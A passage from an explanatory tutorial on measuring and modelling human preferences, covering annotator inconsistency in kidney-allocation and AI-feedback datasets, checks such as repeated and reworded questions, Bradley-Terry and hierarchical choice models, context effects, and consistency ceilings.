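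Boerstler and colleagues take this gap as evidence that people changed how they decided between sessions. But someone with fixed weights who sometimes erred on close calls would also fall short of a rule that never errs. The researchers were also surprised that models of the same person from different sessions agreed with each other only slightly more than with models of other people. This may be partly because they fitted models to all of each person's sessions when comparing different people, but to single sessions when comparing a person with themselves. Models fitted to fewer answers are noisier, so the test probably understates how consistent people are across sessions.

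*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) found similar instability in a larger study, which followed 404 people over three to five sessions and used eight attributes per patient. On average, participants departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case, and again did so more often on close calls. Many of the steadier participants relied on fewer attributes as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, which would favor using their later answers, or they may have grown tired and taken shortcuts, which would favor the earlier ones. The researchers concluded that they could not tell which from the choices alone.

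### Ratings of AI output

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for the same problem in two datasets of the kind that developers use to align language models. In the first, PRISM, people score the replies of AI systems during conversations. The second comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 requests to an AI system was, from 0 to 100.

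The researchers compared the ratings each person gave to similar items and called a pair inconsistent if its ratings were at least 15 points apart. This was true of 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms. Both figures are imperfect measures of inconsistency. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs involved the same reply to the same prompt, and people can reasonably give different replies different scores. The result also depends heavily on which pairs are counted, since the rate is 55% in an appendix analysis of 43,933 similar PRISM pairs.

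The PluriHarms ratings came from seven pairs of requests. In four pairs, one request was worse than the other, for example because it asked for more graphic detail. The three pairs that differed only in wording are better evidence of whether ratings are stable. In those three, 71% of paired ratings were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

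For a stricter test, the researchers examined the 44 PRISM cases in which the same person had rated identical replies from the same AI system at least 15 points apart. On three occasions, one annotator scored the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as confusion or carelessness and one as a real but unsettled opinion.

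The 57% is the share of non-attitudes among cases the researchers had already picked for being inconsistent, not among all annotations. If 50 out of 1,000 repeated ratings were inconsistent, for instance, 57% of those would be less than 3% of the total. The researchers also sorted the cases themselves, largely by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content. They therefore counted all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, as non-attitudes, although a bored annotator could have produced the same scores.

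The paper claims that removing inconsistent annotators flips 18.6% of majority verdicts on whether a request is harmful. According to its appendix, the researchers split the annotators in half by inconsistency and repeatedly drew panels of five. Compared with panels drawn from all annotators, panels from the more consistent half gave a different verdict on 17 of the 150 requests, and panels from the less consistent half did so on 11. The 18.6% figure seems to add these two counts together, but removing the less consistent half changes only 17 verdicts, or 11%.

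A flipped verdict isn't necessarily better than the original. People counted as inconsistent if their ratings varied widely among requests on the same theme, such as self-harm, compared with their ratings overall. This doesn't measure whether they changed their answers when asked again. Li, Mire and colleagues also deliberately chose requests that ranged from harmless to dangerous. Someone who gives a researcher's question about self-harm a 10 and a request for instructions a 90 may be telling them apart, yet would look less consistent than someone who gives both a 90. The consistent half also rated requests as 13 points more harmful on average, so the verdicts may have flipped only because the panel was stricter.

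### Objections to worrying about this

Ghafouri and colleagues respond to several objections, including that better models of error can deal with unstable answers. This is largely right for the kidney choices, since the Bradley-Terry model already allows answers to vary when the options are close. *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* (1974) made a related point against Converse, using the same survey of voters to argue that people can have a real attitude and still vary in how they answer.

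However, a model of error describes how often answers vary, not why. It would assign a 50% probability to choosing either patient both for someone who has carefully judged the two to be equal and for someone who has no idea, though only the second person needs more information. A model that assumes errors centre on zero would also mistake errors that all go in the same direction for real preferences. The two versions of the reactor request got average ratings of 80 and 65, and such a model would treat the gap as a real difference in harm. An analyst could add a term for wording, but only with data that include more than one wording.

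Averaging over many annotators cancels random errors but not systematic ones. About 90 people rated both versions of the reactor request, and the 15-point gap remained. Averaging also hides how many people had an opinion at all. If 40 people in 100 have a view and three quarters of them favour option A, while the other 60 answer at random, A gets 60% of the vote. A is the right winner, but the result looks like mild support from everyone rather than strong support from a minority. Software that advises one renter has nobody else's answers to average. It can ask the same question three times and use the majority answer. If the errors were independent, this would raise the chance of getting the person's usual answer from 86% to about 95%, but few renters would put up with being asked everything three times for long.

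Inattention is a simpler explanation than missing preferences, but it fits only some of the evidence. Four of the 44 PRISM cases looked like carelessness, including one in which an annotator gave scores of 47 and then 1 to a reply that merely repeated the prompt. In Keswani and colleagues' study, people whose answers and fitted models were both unstable took less time than those whose answers alone were unstable. But inattention cannot explain most of what Boerstler and colleagues found, because careless participants would also have made mistakes on the easy cases, and participants scored 99% on those.

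The last objection is cost. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a project of 10,000 annotations would add $250 to a budget of $5,000. Adding reworded items raises the extra cost to 15–25% of the budget, and a full study with retests and interviews adds at least 50%. The cheapest version is easy to justify. The full study makes sense for a dataset that many developers will use or for rules about who gets an organ transplant.

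### A set of checks

No single check covers every fault, so analysts should build several into the questionnaire from the start.

| Check | What it can detect | What it cannot detect | What to do when answers fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat some questions | Non-attitudes, carelessness, changes of mind | Steady misreadings, or why an answer changed | Ask again and offer "equally good" and "no opinion" |
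| Reword some questions | Preferences that depend on the wording | Influences that both wordings share | Rewrite the question, or use several wordings |
| Swap the order of options | A habit of choosing by position | Any other shortcut | Treat the pair as undecided |
| Include an option that is better on every attribute | Inattention, or confusion about the task | Non-attitudes in people who read carefully | Ask why, and set the session aside after several failures |
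| Look for circular choices | Preferences that no utility function can represent | Misreadings, and preferences invented on the spot that happen to be orderly | Try a different kind of model |
| Interview a few people | Different readings of the question | How common each reading is | Rewrite the question and ask it again |

**Repeating questions.** Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats per person. That is enough to catch someone who answers at random, but not to rank people by reliability. If a person's true rate of agreement is 80%, 20 repeats will estimate it with a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. A renter who answers 15 questions can't be asked 20 repeats, so a short interview should include two or three and pool the results over many users. The pooled results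 show which questions are unreliable, but say little about any one person.

Adaptive questioning concentrates on close calls, and anyone will look unreliable if the software repeats only those. Repeating a mixture of easy and close questions is more informative, because wavering on easy ones is more worrying. If questions are repeated after ten minutes, people may remember their answers, whereas after a year they may really have changed their minds. Simon's results suggest waiting about a week, long enough for a temporary shift to wear off. The same repeats are needed to calculate the consistency ceiling, the best accuracy that any model of the person could achieve.

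**Rewording and swapping.** A good rewording keeps the question's meaning and changes only its wording. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" Changing "accurate" to "accurate and complete" would not work, because it adds a second requirement. For the renter, the software could describe flat A as €300 cheaper than flat B, and later B as €300 more expensive than A.

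Someone who changes 15% of their answers when asked identical questions again will change about as many when the questions are reworded or reordered, even if the new wording or order has no effect. Analysts should therefore compare the rate of changed answers with the rate for identical questions, and attribute only the excess to the wording or order. To find out whether a wording affects a group as a whole, researchers only need to show each version to a random half of the participants, but to find out which individuals it affects, they need to show both versions to the same people.

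**An obviously better option.** The software can offer a flat that is both cheaper and closer to work than the alternative. Boerstler and colleagues used a starker version, in which the transplant would shorten one patient's life by years. Somebody clicking at random will pass one such question half the time, but four in a row only one time in 16. The question has to rule out sensible reasons for the "wrong" answer. A renter may suspect that a cheap flat near the centre has damp walls, so the software should say that the two flats are the same in every other way.

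A utility function implies that preferences are transitive, so someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. A single violation proves very little because it could be a mistake. A person who ranks the options A, B, C but makes a mistake on 10% of comparisons will choose in a circle (for example, A over B, B over C and C over A) on 9% of such triples, and a person who tosses a coin for each comparison will do so on 25%. A test of transitivity therefore needs repeated choices and a model of error.

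The psychologist Michel Regenwetter and his colleagues developed tests of this kind. Their approach allows a person's ranking to vary from one moment to the next, and asks whether the choices could have come from a mixture of transitive rankings. Suppose that a renter ranks three flats A, B, C on some days, B, C, A on others and C, A, B on the rest, each equally often. On two days in three they will pick A over B, B over C and C over A. Their most frequent choices run in a circle, even though their ranking on any given day does not. For three options, choices can come from such a mixture only if

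1 ≤ P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

This renter's probabilities add up to exactly 2, so they pass. If each probability were 80%, the sum would be 2.4, and no mixture of transitive rankings could explain it. The test needs a lot of data. With 20 repeats of each pair, the sum still has a margin of error of about 0.3, so the test would detect only a strong circular pattern.

Circular preferences may also be one of the less common faults. In a 1990 study that Slovic describes, 40% to 50% of responses showed preference reversals between choosing and pricing, but only 10% of those reversals came from circular preferences. The other 90% arose because people valued the same option differently when the form of the question changed. Testing a second wording or format is therefore likely to find more problems than testing transitivity, so it is the better check when time is short.

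**Interviews about meaning.** Someone who misreads a question the same way every time will pass all the other checks. To find such misreadings, researchers can ask a few people to restate the question in their own words and say what they pictured as they answered. In the lung exercise, this might have revealed early on that respondents were thinking of survival beyond one year. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend 10 to 20 interviews. Fifteen interviews would have about a two in three chance of including someone with a misreading as common as the one Converse found, and a 79% chance if one person in ten misread the question the same way.

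With more data, analysts can also test whether a question works differently for different groups. They match people from two groups who gave similar answers to the other questions on a topic, then check whether the groups still differ on the remaining one. If they do, that question may mean something different to each group. This test requires several questions on the same topic and can't show how each group interpreted the question, so analysts still need the interviews.

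### What to do with answers that fail

Conflicting answers on a close call should be kept. Like an answer of "equally good", they help to estimate the person's weights, and a choice model can use them as they are. Answers should be left out if they come from a session in which the person several times failed to choose an obviously better option. Answers from people who turn out to have misread the question should also be left out until those people have answered a corrected version.

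If a renter has no view on whether flats should face north or south (a non-attitude), the software should record that and keep the weight on direction uncertain. If the answer would change its recommendation, it can explain what difference the direction makes and ask again. Constructed preferences need more care because they contain some information. Giving people time, facts and a few practice questions may help them settle on a view. If their answer still depends on the wording, the software should check whether its recommendation does too, and tell them if so.

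When someone seems to have changed their mind, the simplest test is to show them both answers and ask which one they stand by and why. For example, a kidney patient's relative might choose one patient for a transplant at first and a different one later. If they say "I hadn't thought about how long people wait," that is a reason to use the later answer. If they can't remember why they chose either patient, there is reason not to trust either answer very much.

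Removing whole people is riskier, because it changes whose preferences the model represents. In PluriHarms, keeping only the "consistent" half would have produced a stricter standard of harm. Developers also can't avoid the problem by recruiting more reliable annotators, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education, politics and other traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency. They leave open whether filtering improves reward models. Until someone shows that it does, analysts should choose their exclusion rules before seeing the results, and publish the verdicts both with and without the excluded people.

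## Fitting a model of how people choose

Once the answers pass these checks, an analyst turns them into weights, usually by finding the weights that make the person's answers most probable.

### Estimating weights from comparisons

Suppose a renter compares the three flats from the first example and picks A over B, B over C and A over C. With weights of 5 for rent and 2.5 for the commute, the Bradley-Terry formula gives these answers probabilities of 73%, 88% and 95%. Their product, 0.61, is the likelihood of those weights. Swapping the weights, so that the commute counts for 5 and rent for 2.5, gives a likelihood of only 0.08. Software searches for the weights with the highest likelihood, and usually works with its logarithm:

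log-likelihood(w) = sum over answers of log σ(w·(chosen option − rejected option))

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), the same logistic function as before. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the answers are independent, as *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025) notes. That assumption fails if a renter remembers an earlier answer and repeats it to seem consistent.

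Three answers are too few for this method. Weights of 4 for rent and 0 for the commute also have a likelihood of 0.61, so the answers fit a renter who ignores the commute as well as they fit one who would pay €6 to save a minute. Doubling the weights of 5 and 2.5 raises the likelihood to 0.86, and multiplying them by ten brings it almost to 1. Whenever a set of weights predicts every answer correctly, scaling up those weights keeps raising the likelihood, and the software ends up treating the renter as someone who never makes a mistake.

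The standard remedy is to subtract a penalty for large weights, such as 0.02 times the sum of their squares, from the log-likelihood. The weights 5 and 2.5 then score −1.11, the doubled weights score −2.65, and 4 and 0 score −0.81, which is very close to the best possible. The penalty stops the weights from growing, but because it favors small weights, it also pushes the commuting weight to about 0 without any evidence that commuting doesn't matter.

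This penalty is equivalent to a normal prior on each weight, with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. The choice of prior can matter a lot. In one test in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), a Bradley-Terry model found the best item in about 56% of cases when one setting of the prior was 5, and in about 72% when it was 100. Analysts should therefore try several priors and check whether the recommendation changes. Keeping the whole distribution over weights, as Wang and colleagues do, shows that the commute weight is still uncertain and worth asking about.

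### Borrowing from other people

What other renters want is a better starting point than zero. A hierarchical model assumes that each person's weights come from a distribution shared by a group:

w<sub>i</sub> ~ Normal(group average, group covariance)

The software estimates the group's distribution and each person's weights together. The fewer answers a person gives, the more their estimate depends on the group. Suppose commute weights average 2.5 among renters, with a standard deviation of 1, and one renter's answers alone give an estimate of 0, with a standard error of 2. The model averages the two figures, weighting each by one divided by the square of its standard deviation or standard error, and gets 2.0. If the renter gives 16 times as many answers and they alone still give an estimate of 0, the standard error and the model's estimate both fall to 0.5.

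The covariance lets the model use what it learns about one weight to estimate another. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, give the example of a culture that places a high value on infants and so probably also on pregnant women. They used data from the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare, and described each outcome by 18 features, such as how many of the people saved were old or doctors. For groups of 4 to 128 people, they fitted the models to eight answers from each person and predicted that person's next five.

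The hierarchical model's predictions improved steadily as the group grew. A model that treated each person separately did not improve, because other people's answers had no effect on it. Models with a single set of weights for everyone also improved, but the hierarchical model predicted better because it allowed for individual differences.

Borrowing can make estimates worse for people with unusual preferences. If half of the renters would pay €2 to save a minute and half would pay €10, as in the earlier example, a normal distribution centred on €6 pulls everyone's estimate towards a value that nobody holds. If a plot of the individual estimates shows two humps, the analyst should fit two groups instead of one.

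Reward models have the same shortage of answers per person. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) cites a dataset of 240,000 comparisons of language models by 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, which is too few to fit a separate neural network to each user. *LoRe* (2025) learns a small number of reward functions from all users together, then fits only one weight per function for each new user. In the notation of *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026), the probability that user u prefers one response to another is σ(Δ·Vw<sub>u</sub>), where Δ is the difference between the two responses in the network's internal representation, V holds the shared functions and w<sub>u</sub> is the user's list of weights. This is the same linear model as the flat-hunter's, except that the attributes are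 learned from data. The method works only for users whose tastes resemble some mixture of the shared functions.

### A perfect fit to the wrong model

So far we have assumed a linear model with uncertain weights. But someone might instead compare options on the most important attribute alone and look at the next one only to break a tie. Economists call this a lexicographic rule because dictionaries order words the same way.

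Three attributes that each take the levels 0, 1 and 2 give 27 options and 351 pairs. A linear model with weights of 9, 3 and 1 reproduces this person's choice in every pair. One extra level of the most important attribute adds 9, while the other two attributes together can add at most 3 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 8.

Now suppose attributes can also take level 3. The linear model gives (0, 3, 3) a score of 12 and (1, 0, 0) a score of 9, so it recommends the first. The rule-follower would choose the second, because it is better on the attribute that matters most. The model predicted all 351 earlier choices correctly, but that did not show how the person decides.

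Weights of 16, 4 and 1 would have handled level 3 correctly, and they fit the original pairs just as well. No test on levels 0 to 2 could distinguish the two sets, and a penalty on large weights favours the set with smaller weights, which fails at level 3. If the attributes vary continuously, no weights work, because a tiny difference in the most important attribute would have to outweigh the largest possible difference in the others.

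The software can test whether someone always puts the top attribute first by offering a very small loss on it in exchange for larger and larger gains on the rest. Someone who weighs the attributes against each other will accept at some point, while someone who follows the rule will keep refusing. Analysts should also treat any prediction outside the range of the original questions as untested, however well the model did within it.

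### Models closer to how people decide

Few people follow a strict lexicographic rule, but the kidney interviews described earlier turned up many thresholds and shortcuts. Cousins and colleagues designed a model to learn such rules from a person's choices. It first converts each attribute into a score, using a curve that can have any shape as long as it never changes direction. It then adds up the scores and compares the totals:

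P(A over B) = σ(sum over attributes j of [h<sub>j</sub>(a<sub>j</sub>) − h<sub>j</sub>(b<sub>j</sub>)])

If every curve h<sub>j</sub> is a straight line, this is the ordinary linear model. If someone cares only whether a patient has dependents, not how many, the curve for dependents jumps between zero and one and then stays flat. One attribute can also change the curves for the others. For example, life years might count only for patients without dependents.

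The researchers derived this form from a few conditions on choice. For example, the probabilities of choosing A over B and B over C must determine the probability of choosing A over C. These conditions are weaker than those of classical choice theory, but some shortcuts still violate them. Someone who only tallies advantages gives one point to the option with more life years, whether the comparison is 2 against 1, 1 against 0, or 2 against 0. No curve can reproduce these scores, because the gap between 0 and 2 must equal the sum of the two smaller gaps.

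They tested the model on 15 and 40 participants from Boerstler and colleagues' two kidney studies, and on five simulated decision makers with known rules and 1,000 comparisons each. They fitted a separate model to each person, using 70% of the answers, and measured its accuracy on the rest:

| Model | First kidney study | Second kidney study | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (linear) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
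| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Additive curves (splines) | 87% | 84% | 88% |
| Random forest | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |
| Cousins and colleagues' model | 90% | 90% | 89% |

For real people, the new model and the linear one are practically tied in accuracy, given standard deviations of 4 to 11 points. The argument for the new model is that its curves are more informative. For one participant, they suggest that having any dependents mattered much more than how many, that past crimes hardly mattered, and that life years mattered only when a patient had no dependents. The linear model showed only which attributes were important. For this participant, it was 76% accurate and the new model was 78% accurate.

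The researchers could check the simulated people's curves against their true rules. For one simulated person, whose rule they describe in detail, the model correctly found a jump at six years of waiting. The researchers can't check real participants' curves this way, so each curve is a hypothesis about how someone decides. The obvious next step is to ask the participants whether their curves are right.

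Another weakness of the standard model appears when people choose from more than two options. *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a trip to Paris, which 70% of people choose, and a trip to London, which 30% choose. Both include free coffee. If the same London trip is then also offered without coffee, and 40% of people now choose London with coffee, the inferior option has made London with coffee more popular. This is a context effect, and the Bradley-Terry model cannot produce it. In the model's version for several options, a new option takes the same proportion from each of the others, so London with coffee could never rise above 30%.

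The researchers started from a theory that explains such effects without assuming that preferences change. A person has only a rough sense of how good each trip is, but can easily see that one London trip beats the other. That comparison is evidence that the London trip with coffee is good, so someone who combines both kinds of information will choose it more often. Calculating the probability of a choice under this theory is too slow for practical use, because the software can't observe the person's rough impressions and has to average over all the possible ones. The researchers therefore trained two neural networks on simulated decisions. The first learned to estimate the utilities a person would infer from such impressions. The second, called the surrogate, learned to predict the choice directly from the options and the weights, and it is fast enough to fit to real answers.

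They compared the surrogate with the Bradley-Terry model and with the linear context logit, in which the weights shift with the average attributes of the options on offer. They also tested a combination of the surrogate and shifting weights. The table gives the negative log-likelihood of choices that the models had not seen, so lower is better:

| What people chose between | Bradley-Terry | Linear context logit | Surrogate | Combination |
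|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three hotels | 573 | 553 | 536 | 536 |
| Two voting districts (which is more compact) | 3,432 | 3,305 | 3,371 | 3,276 |
| Six alternative-fuel cars | 7,414 | 7,290 | 7,322 | 7,345 |
| Three rental properties (which is the best value) | 103,669 | 100,683 | 100,450 | 99,147 |

The combination predicted best or joint best on three of the four datasets, improving on Bradley-Terry by 4% to 7%. It did worse than the linear context logit on the car dataset, possibly because the training data had too few different sets of cars. The original researchers designed the hotel and rental questions to provoke context effects, so the gain would probably be smaller on an ordinary list of flats.

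For the voting districts, De Peuter and colleagues could check the utilities as well as the predicted choices, because separate groups of people had ranked six sets of districts by compactness. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones, agreement with people's rankings was 0.16 for Bradley-Terry, 0.29 for the linear context logit, 0.53 for the combination and 0.62 for the surrogate. The linear context logit had predicted the choices better than the surrogate, yet it recovered the rankings much less well. There were only six sets, and the surrogate also benefited from a prior that the researchers had designed using their knowledge of the theory. But the result shows that a model with better predictions can have worse utilities with real people, as well as in the arithmetic example of the rule-follower.

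The surrogate can handle only a fixed number of options at a time. Asking users about pairs can keep third options from influencing their answers, but those options can still influence the final choice if the system presents a list of recommendations.

### Getting people to answer as the model assumes

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tried changing how people answer instead of changing the model to suit them. Participants learned a game in which a van loses a point per move, gains a point per coin and earns 50 points for reaching its destination. They then saw pairs of short paths and chose one from each pair.

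There are two natural ways to compare such paths. One is to count the points collected so far. The other is to ask what final score is still possible, which gives credit to a path that has collected nothing yet but is heading for the destination. An algorithm that assumes one rule while people use the other will learn the wrong utilities. The researchers tried to move people towards each rule by displaying the relevant numbers beside each path, by training people to apply the rule, or by rewording the question. The table gives the share of choices that matched the rule, without and with the intervention:

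| Intervention | People per group | Points so far | Best possible final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the numbers | 39–43 | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Train people, then test them on the same game | 10 | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Train people, then test them on a different game | 10 | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
| Reword the question | 9 | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

Displaying the numbers had a large effect, but it requires knowing the utilities in advance, so it can't be used to discover them. Training worked within one game, but training on the final-score rule had no effect on choices in a new game, perhaps because people were tired after learning a harder rule and then a second game. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved people towards the points rule, but asking which reflected "better decision-making" did not move them towards the final-score rule. In a version of the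 game with random jumps, rewording the question did not significantly improve the match between people's choices and the intended rule. Most of the groups were very small, and the significance tests treated several hundred choices by nine or ten people as independent, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

The utilities did not always improve when people's choices followed the assumed model more closely. Even after people were trained to use the points rule, the algorithm that assumed this rule often failed to learn how to play well. The researchers found that this was at least partly because few pairs included a path that had already reached the destination. Adding 50 artificial comparisons with such a path helped.

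Whether such interventions improve measurement depends on what they change. In the lung exercise, making the survival period clearer would have made the answers more accurate without telling anyone how much survival should count. The training in the van game, however, gave people feedback on which choice was correct. Many of the answers from participants trained on the points rule followed that rule, but these participants rated how often they agreed with it at 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 6.3 for those trained on the final-score rule.

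This did little harm in a game whose scores the researchers had set, but nobody can assign the correct points to a kidney patient. If a hospital taught respondents to add up points for each patient, a linear model would fit their answers closely, but the fit would be evidence that the teaching worked, not of what respondents value. Designers can reasonably explain the facts, the time period and the meaning of the question. Before teaching a rule for combining attributes, they should ask respondents whether they endorse it. They should also compare the choices of trained respondents with those of untrained people.

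### When attributes vary together

No model or amount of training can settle a question about preferences if the data lack the necessary comparisons. Suppose that in every pair a renter sees, the flat closer to work is also quieter, by exactly the same amount on the rescaled attributes. The two attributes then affect the answers only through the sum of their weights. Weights of 4 for the commute and 0 for quiet, 2 for each, or 0 and 4 all give the same predictions for these pairs. Of the three, the squared penalty from earlier favors 2 and 2, because they have the smallest sum of squares. The three sets of weights can lead to different recommendations when a flat is close to work but noisy, and showing the renter more pairs like the earlier ones would not reveal which set is right.

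Language models also have to guess in this situation. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient who always chooses doctors who take time to explain the options, all of whom happen to be family doctors. An assistant might conclude that the patient wants clear explanations, or that they want family doctors.

The benchmark creates this ambiguity on purpose. A language model reads 5, 20 or 40 choices by a user who consistently prefers, for example, software that avoids harm and adapts to its users over software that corrects past errors and stays the same. The value (avoiding harm) and the surface feature (adapting) always occur together in these choices. In the test question, one option has the preferred value and the other has the preferred surface feature.

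Nine models from Google, OpenAI and Meta followed the value only 30% of the time on average, and none reached 50%. Showing them 40 examples instead of five made no difference. Telling them to generalize from the underlying value raised the average to 33%, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

A low score isn't strictly an error, since the examples fit both explanations equally well. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that predicting the choice that matches the value is not always reasonable, and that such perfect overlap is a worst case. But a model with no leaning would have scored about 50%. These models strongly favored surface features, and a user couldn't notice this until the value and the surface features pointed to different choices. The assistant in the example should ask whether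 the patient would see a specialist who explains things well.

The best remedy for a fitted model is also to include a few questions that offer a quiet flat far from work against a noisy one nearby. The answers will separate the weight on noise from the weight on distance. The analyst can check beforehand where such questions are needed by measuring how strongly the attributes correlate across the planned questions.

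If the data already exist, developers can add artificial comparisons. In a hotel task in *Selective Tie Learning* (2026), utility depended on price, distance and star rating. Seven other fields, such as the building's age, were positively correlated with utility in training and negatively correlated with it in the test. The researchers added pairs of hotels that differed only in those seven fields and labelled them as ties. With 500 ties, a language model's accuracy on the reversed test was 92.1% with one way of choosing the ties and 74.6% with another. The method depends on knowing that the seven fields don't matter. If some travellers do care about a building's age, the added ties train the model to ignore that preference.

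Removing an unwanted attribute by statistical adjustment carries a similar risk. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) points out that a longer story can also be better, so subtracting the effect of length also removes some of the effect of quality.

### How simple a model can be

Linear models leave out thresholds, shortcuts and context effects, yet they often predict well. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reviewed evidence that they predict outcomes such as students' grades better than experts' intuition does. Even "improper" models, whose weights nobody had optimized, did better than intuition, including models that weighted every attribute equally. One example, retold in *The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026), is a model that subtracts how often a couple argue from how often they have sex.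 The result was positive for 28 of 30 happy couples.

Equal weights do well because they contain no estimation error. They are wrong by a fixed amount, whereas fitted weights also vary with the particular answers in the sample, and with few answers that variation can cause more error than using equal weights. Using equal weights still requires someone to choose the right attributes and know whether more or less of each is better.

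However, Dawes was predicting outcomes, and advice often depends on a trade-off that equal weights get wrong. With equal weights on the rescaled attributes, flat B scores 1.05 and flat A 0.95, so the software would recommend B to a renter whose weights favour A by a clear margin. Equal weights imply that saving a minute is worth €12 a month, twice what this renter would pay. They are still a useful benchmark, and a fitted model that predicts new answers no better than equal weights do needs more data or fewer attributes.

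A flexible model can need a lot of data before it predicts better than a simple one. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) used 15 million decisions from the Moral Machine to compare a simple choice model with 22 parameters to a neural network with more than 3,000. With small samples, the simple model predicted much better. The network overtook it only as the samples grew, and with all the data it was 76.8% accurate, compared with 75.6% for the simple model. Even a table of the most common answer to each dilemma, checked against the same data, would be only 80.4% accurate.

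The network's more important use was in finding where the simple model went wrong. That model subtracted points for swerving and for crossing illegally, and together these penalties could outweigh the difference between a person and an animal. It therefore predicted that people would save a dog crossing legally rather than a jaywalking human, but most people would save the human. Agrawal and colleagues added a term for choices between humans and animals, looked for the next large disagreement with the network, and repeated the process. After four rounds the simple model also reached 76.8%, and every term still had a meaning that people could discuss.

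They compared the simple model with the network rather than with the raw answers, because the largest gaps between the simple model and the raw answers were often noise. In one dilemma, 99% of 649 people appeared to sacrifice four humans to save a dog and three cats, but in 44 similar dilemmas, only 11% to 26% did so.

With only 15 answers from a renter, the analyst should use at most a linear model with a prior from other renters. With hundreds of answers from one person, as in the kidney studies, the analyst can try a separate curve for each attribute and keep the curves if they improve predictions or reveal a rule that the person recognizes. A neural network makes sense when many thousands of answers are available, or when the options are texts or images with no list of attributes. If it predicts new answers better than the linear model, the analyst should find the cases where it does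 better and check whether one more attribute, threshold or interaction would explain them.

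## Testing whether the model predicts the person

Nobody can observe what a person truly prefers, so every test of a preference model compares its predictions with something else the person says or does, such as an answer they give five minutes later or the flat they rent next spring. A model can pass one of these tests and fail the other.

### Five tests, from weakest to strongest

| Compare the model with | What a good result shows | What it can miss |
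|---|---|---|
| Answers kept out of the fitting | The model predicts more than the answers it learned from | Moods and shortcuts that affected the whole session |
| Answers on another day | The model has captured something that lasts | Steady misreadings, and what people do when a choice has consequences |
| A choice between two models' recommendations | One model gives better advice than the other | Whether either recommendation is good |
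| Real choices | The preference holds when acting on it costs something | Habit, lack of options, and the influence of the software itself |
| Satisfaction months later | The person is glad of the result | Options they never tried |

Held-out accuracy is the share of a person's answers that the model predicts correctly, counting only answers that weren't used to fit it. It is the easiest test to run, but it is noisy for a single person. If a model predicts 81% of 50 held-out answers, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points. A renter who answers 15 questions doesn't provide enough answers for a test of that size, so the software can fit the model 15 times, each time leaving out a different answer and predicting it, and pool the results over many renters.

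Asking people to choose between recommendations is closer to the purpose of decision support, and the COVID-19 experiment described earlier did this. But people can prefer one recommendation to another even when both are bad. Johnston and colleagues mention an earlier study that avoided this problem. Its 40 participants first gave their preferences over all 100 apartments on a list, then compared their own favourites with the apartments the software recommended.

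Real choices are stronger evidence, but the software can cause the choice it predicts. If a website puts flat A at the top of the list and the renter takes it, the renter may have chosen it because it was listed first. The analyst can record the prediction without showing it to the renter, or randomize the order of the list for some users.

People's later satisfaction with their choice is the measure closest to the purpose of the advice, but it is also the hardest to interpret. The tenant of flat A has never lived in flat B, may have got used to the commute, and may blame the software for a noisy neighbour. A fair test would randomly assign people to advice from different models and compare their satisfaction months later.

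### How high a perfect model would score

The consistency ceiling mentioned earlier exists because people sometimes depart from their usual answer, and no model can predict exactly when. If a renter gives their usual answer 90% of the time, a model that always predicted the usual answer would score 90% on new answers, which is the ceiling.

The analyst has to infer this ceiling from repeated questions. Two answers to the same question agree if both are the usual answer or both are lapses:

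r = p² + (1 − p)² = 0.81 + 0.01 = 82%

Here p is the probability of the usual answer and r is the retest agreement. Solving for p gives p = (1 + √(2r − 1)) / 2, so a retest agreement of 82% implies a ceiling of 90%. The ceiling is higher than the retest agreement because a retest compares two error-prone answers, while a test of a perfect model involves only one.

Now suppose a fitted model has a held-out accuracy, a, of 81%. Let q be the share of questions on which it predicts the renter's usual answer. It scores a point when it predicts the usual answer and the renter gives it, and also when it predicts the other answer and the renter happens to lapse:

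a = qp + (1 − q)(1 − p), so q = (a − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1) = 0.71 / 0.8 = 89%

This model is wrong about the renter's usual answer on one question in nine. Dividing 81 by 82 gives 99%, which makes the model look almost perfect, but a perfect model would score 110% by this measure and a coin toss would score 61%.

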